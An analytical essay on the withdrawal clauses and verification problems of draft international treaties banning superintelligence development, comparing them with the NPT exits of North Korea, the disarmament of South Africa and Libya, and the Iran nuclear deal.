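The ban would have no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would move its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to an approved place outside its territory, or permanently disable them. Even then, the other parties could take Protective Actions if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

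The phrase about extraordinary events comes from older arms treaties, but Scher and colleagues say the surrender of hardware goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

| Agreement | Notice | What a state must give up before leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 drafts | 12 months | AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Not in force |
| NPT | 3 months | Nothing | North Korea |
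| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nothing | Nobody |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Nothing | United States, 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | Nothing | Nobody |

The drafters want leaving to be hard because others might follow if one country left to race for superintelligence. They also hope that if a state has verifiably given up its chips, the others will have less reason to attack it.

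A year's notice may be too long for an honest state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, based on the case of a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If the outsider built as quickly, a member that gave notice when construction began would still be under the ban's limits for eight months after the data centre opened, and would have to surrender its own chips under Article XV in the meantime.

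The departing state could endanger the remaining states by using its chips for training during the notice period. A million H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 about 24 times in a year. Neither draft sets a deadline within the 12 months for shutting down or removing the chips, so a state could keep them until the last week. Inspectors would still be watching, but a safer rule would require a shutdown within days of the notice and allow the rest of the year for removing the hardware.

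### North Korea's exit from the NPT

The NPT requires a departing state to explain its reasons to the UN Security Council, but the AI drafts do not. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months' notice is meant to give the council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace, though North Korea gave it only one day.

In March 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA over special inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In December 2002 the United States and its partners stopped sending the fuel oil that North Korea received for freezing its plutonium production. North Korea responded by removing the IAEA's cameras and seals at Yongbyon and expelling three inspectors, according to Asia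 Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained. PBS (2003) quoted its statement that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the general view is that North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan said North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the procedure. The United States sought a Security Council statement, but China and Russia blocked it, according to the Acronym Institute. The UN imposed sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

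A longer notice period would probably have changed little, because North Korea expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit. The American Society of International Law's *NORTH KOREA'S WITHDRAWAL FROM THE NUCLEAR NONPROLIFERATION TREATY* points out that the country's agreement with the IAEA was valid only while it was a party to the NPT, so the inspectors had no agreement to rely on after it left. The AI drafts similarly don't oblige a former member to keep admitting inspectors, though they allow force against it. A separate inspection agreement that outlasted membership would give the other parties a milder option than force.

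### Whether it is really a right to leave

A state that withdraws under Article XV gains very little. It would no longer have to admit inspectors or help enforce the ban, but it would have no large AI clusters, no means of making chips and no protection from attack if it tried to replace them. Critics can fairly say that this is hardly a right to withdraw. The drafters more or less accept this, since the notes on If Anyone Builds It say that a departing state would forfeit its right to AI infrastructure in the eyes of all parties. If one ASI could kill everyone, as the drafters believe, a real right to leave and build one would defeat the purpose of the ban.

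The withdrawal clause could have been left out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally gives no right to withdraw, unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke would omit the clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But governments like to be able to withdraw, and some might refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't let them.

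A second objection is that a state planning to build ASI would ignore Article XV, keep its chips and expel the inspectors. A determined government probably would. The article would still be useful in that case, because refusing to hand over the chips would be an obvious breach that the other parties could act on without proving how the chips were being used. Article XV would also give a safe way out to governments that wanted to leave for other reasons, such as anger at how the United States and China ran the council.

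The clause works worst for a state that wants to leave because a rival is cheating. That is probably the best reason to leave, yet Article XV would disarm the honest state while the rival kept cheating. The Vienna Convention helps somewhat by letting states suspend their own obligations, without withdrawing, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it might under an arms treaty. The ban could allow a narrower response, in which the accuser would keep its chips, subject to inspection, until the council ruled on the rival.

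States might also be more willing to stay if they knew how the ban would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI pursue what its developers intend, and a globally monitored project can proceed cautiously. Finke prefers a deadline. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the ban for two years or end it. A deadline gives an impatient government a reason to wait, but as Finke notes, developers might spend the last years preparing to race.

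### What a state would gain by joining or returning

MIRI proposes to attract states by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. A country that had surrendered its own chips could then run existing AI models for its hospitals or schools on supervised machines. With a former defector, this would work better than returning its chips, since the other parties could withdraw access at once if it cheated. But for the same reason, the country would depend on the goodwill of the governments that had just forced it to give in.

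A returning state would also want assurance that nobody would attack it. Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits of membership, but their draft contains no promise to defend members, and Article XII lets parties act against members as well as outsiders. The state could reasonably ask for a pledge that nobody would use force as long as inspectors had full access and reported no violation. Some governments would resist such a pledge because it would limit their freedom to act on secret intelligence.

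The drafts are also vague about ending sanctions. They require an attacker to tell its target what would stop the attack, but they contain no equivalent rule for sanctions. A government under sanctions could therefore shut down its project without knowing whether the sanctions would be lifted.

### South Africa, Libya and Iran

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered its six bombs dismantled after he took office in 1989, and the country joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. On the same day, President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions, which Congress had imposed over apartheid, not the bombs. De Klerk did not reveal the weapons until March 1993. The IAEA checked the uranium production records and found no sign that any uranium was missing.

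South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons largely for its own reasons. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether promises can persuade a reluctant government, but it shows that a government can convince others it has disarmed if it wants to. The benefits also lasted. The Security Council ended its arms embargo on South Africa in May 1994, after the country's first democratic election.

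Libya was more reluctant and bargained. It announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But leaked American cables show that in November 2009 Libya held back its last highly enriched uranium for about a month, while Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained that the United States had not kept its promises.

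NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya did more damage to the precedent. The United States had offered Libya trade and diplomatic relations, but not protection if its government attacked its own people, so it arguably broke no promise. North Korea, for one, still took Gaddafi's fall as a warning against disarming. An enforcer of a superintelligence ban would have to say whether its pledge not to attack ruled out only attacks over AI or also intervention in a civil war.

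The 2015 agreement with Iran is the clearest case of a government withdrawing promised benefits. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, including putting about 13,000 centrifuges into storage, and most of the sanctions ended. The agency was still reporting that Iran was within the limits when President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too, which it began to do the next year.

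A state considering giving up an ASI project would have to guess what future American presidents would do. The deal would have a 42% chance of surviving three changes of president if each new president had a one in four chance of cancelling it. A treaty ratified by the Senate might be harder to leave than the Iran agreement, which was a political commitment.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, while it was a member of the NPT. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, said that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented further strikes, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. On 23 November 2026 the committee's chairman said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов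 спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* reports. Iran was not simply a compliant state, since it had enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need, but its lawmakers' argument would appeal to any member of an ASI ban that obeyed the rules and still feared an attack.

### Proving that a state has stopped

Before the parties lifted sanctions, inspectors would compare the state's surrendered chips with the sales records and check the serial numbers. They would also have to account for its chipmaking equipment and work out what it had trained, using power records, logs and interviews. Even if inspectors could trace 99% of the 100,000 H100s a state had bought, a training run on the missing 1,000 could reach the training limit in a month.

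The terms of inspectors' access would have to be explicit. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said a deal between the United States and Iran gave his inspectors access, days after Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that by November inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power station, and that Iran wanted a wider political agreement before letting them back.

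Once inspectors have access, uranium is easier to account for than a trained model. Uranium that enters an enrichment plant has to leave as enriched uranium or waste, so inspectors in South Africa could compare the quantities and look for a shortfall. Centrifuges are also large enough to count and lock away. But copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors could watch officials delete the weights from every computer in a data centre and still not know whether somebody had kept a copy on a portable drive.

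A hidden copy would also need little hardware. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is below the ban's 16-chip threshold, so a state could run it on a cluster it didn't have to declare. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would need controls on running AI as well as on training it, and that these would be more invasive.

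The parties could safely ignore a missing copy of a model that was no better than those anyone can download, but if the model were far more capable, they might want to inspect even small clusters for years. Inspectors would therefore need to test the model's capabilities before deleting it, on an isolated computer and with officials from several countries present, so that no single enforcer could take a copy.

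Even after a state returned to compliance, its researchers would still know how they had built the banned AI. South Africa gave up its bombs, but some of the expertise behind them spread. In September 2004, South African police seized 11 containers of equipment made for Libya's uranium enrichment plant, and one of the businessmen they arrested had reportedly supplied South Africa's programme years earlier. AI expertise could be passed on without shipping equipment, since a few pages of notes might be enough to explain a more efficient training method.

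Governments can make this less likely by giving the researchers other work. From 1994 an international centre in Moscow, financed mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 1992 the United States also made up to 750 visas available to such scientists, a measure that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for offering asylum to informants. The payments MIRI proposes for AI developers could serve the same purpose. Inspectors could also interview the developers regularly, although an interview cannot show that someone has stopped thinking about a problem.

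Even a state that seems to have cooperated fully may have kept something back. After Gaddafi fell, Libya's new authorities found chemical shells that his government had never declared. The parties to an ASI ban would have to decide how much doubt to accept before lifting the sanctions. If they waited for complete proof, they would never lift them, and a state that expected this would have little reason to give up its project.

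The parties could lift different measures at different times. Once inspectors had accounted for nearly all the chips, the parties could release frozen assets and restore ordinary trade. They could keep the chip embargo for much longer, since hidden weights and trained researchers are most dangerous when they have hardware. In the meantime, they could offer the state supervised computing. The state would need to know from the start what it had to do to reach each stage, and the first benefits should be hard to take back, such as money already paid.
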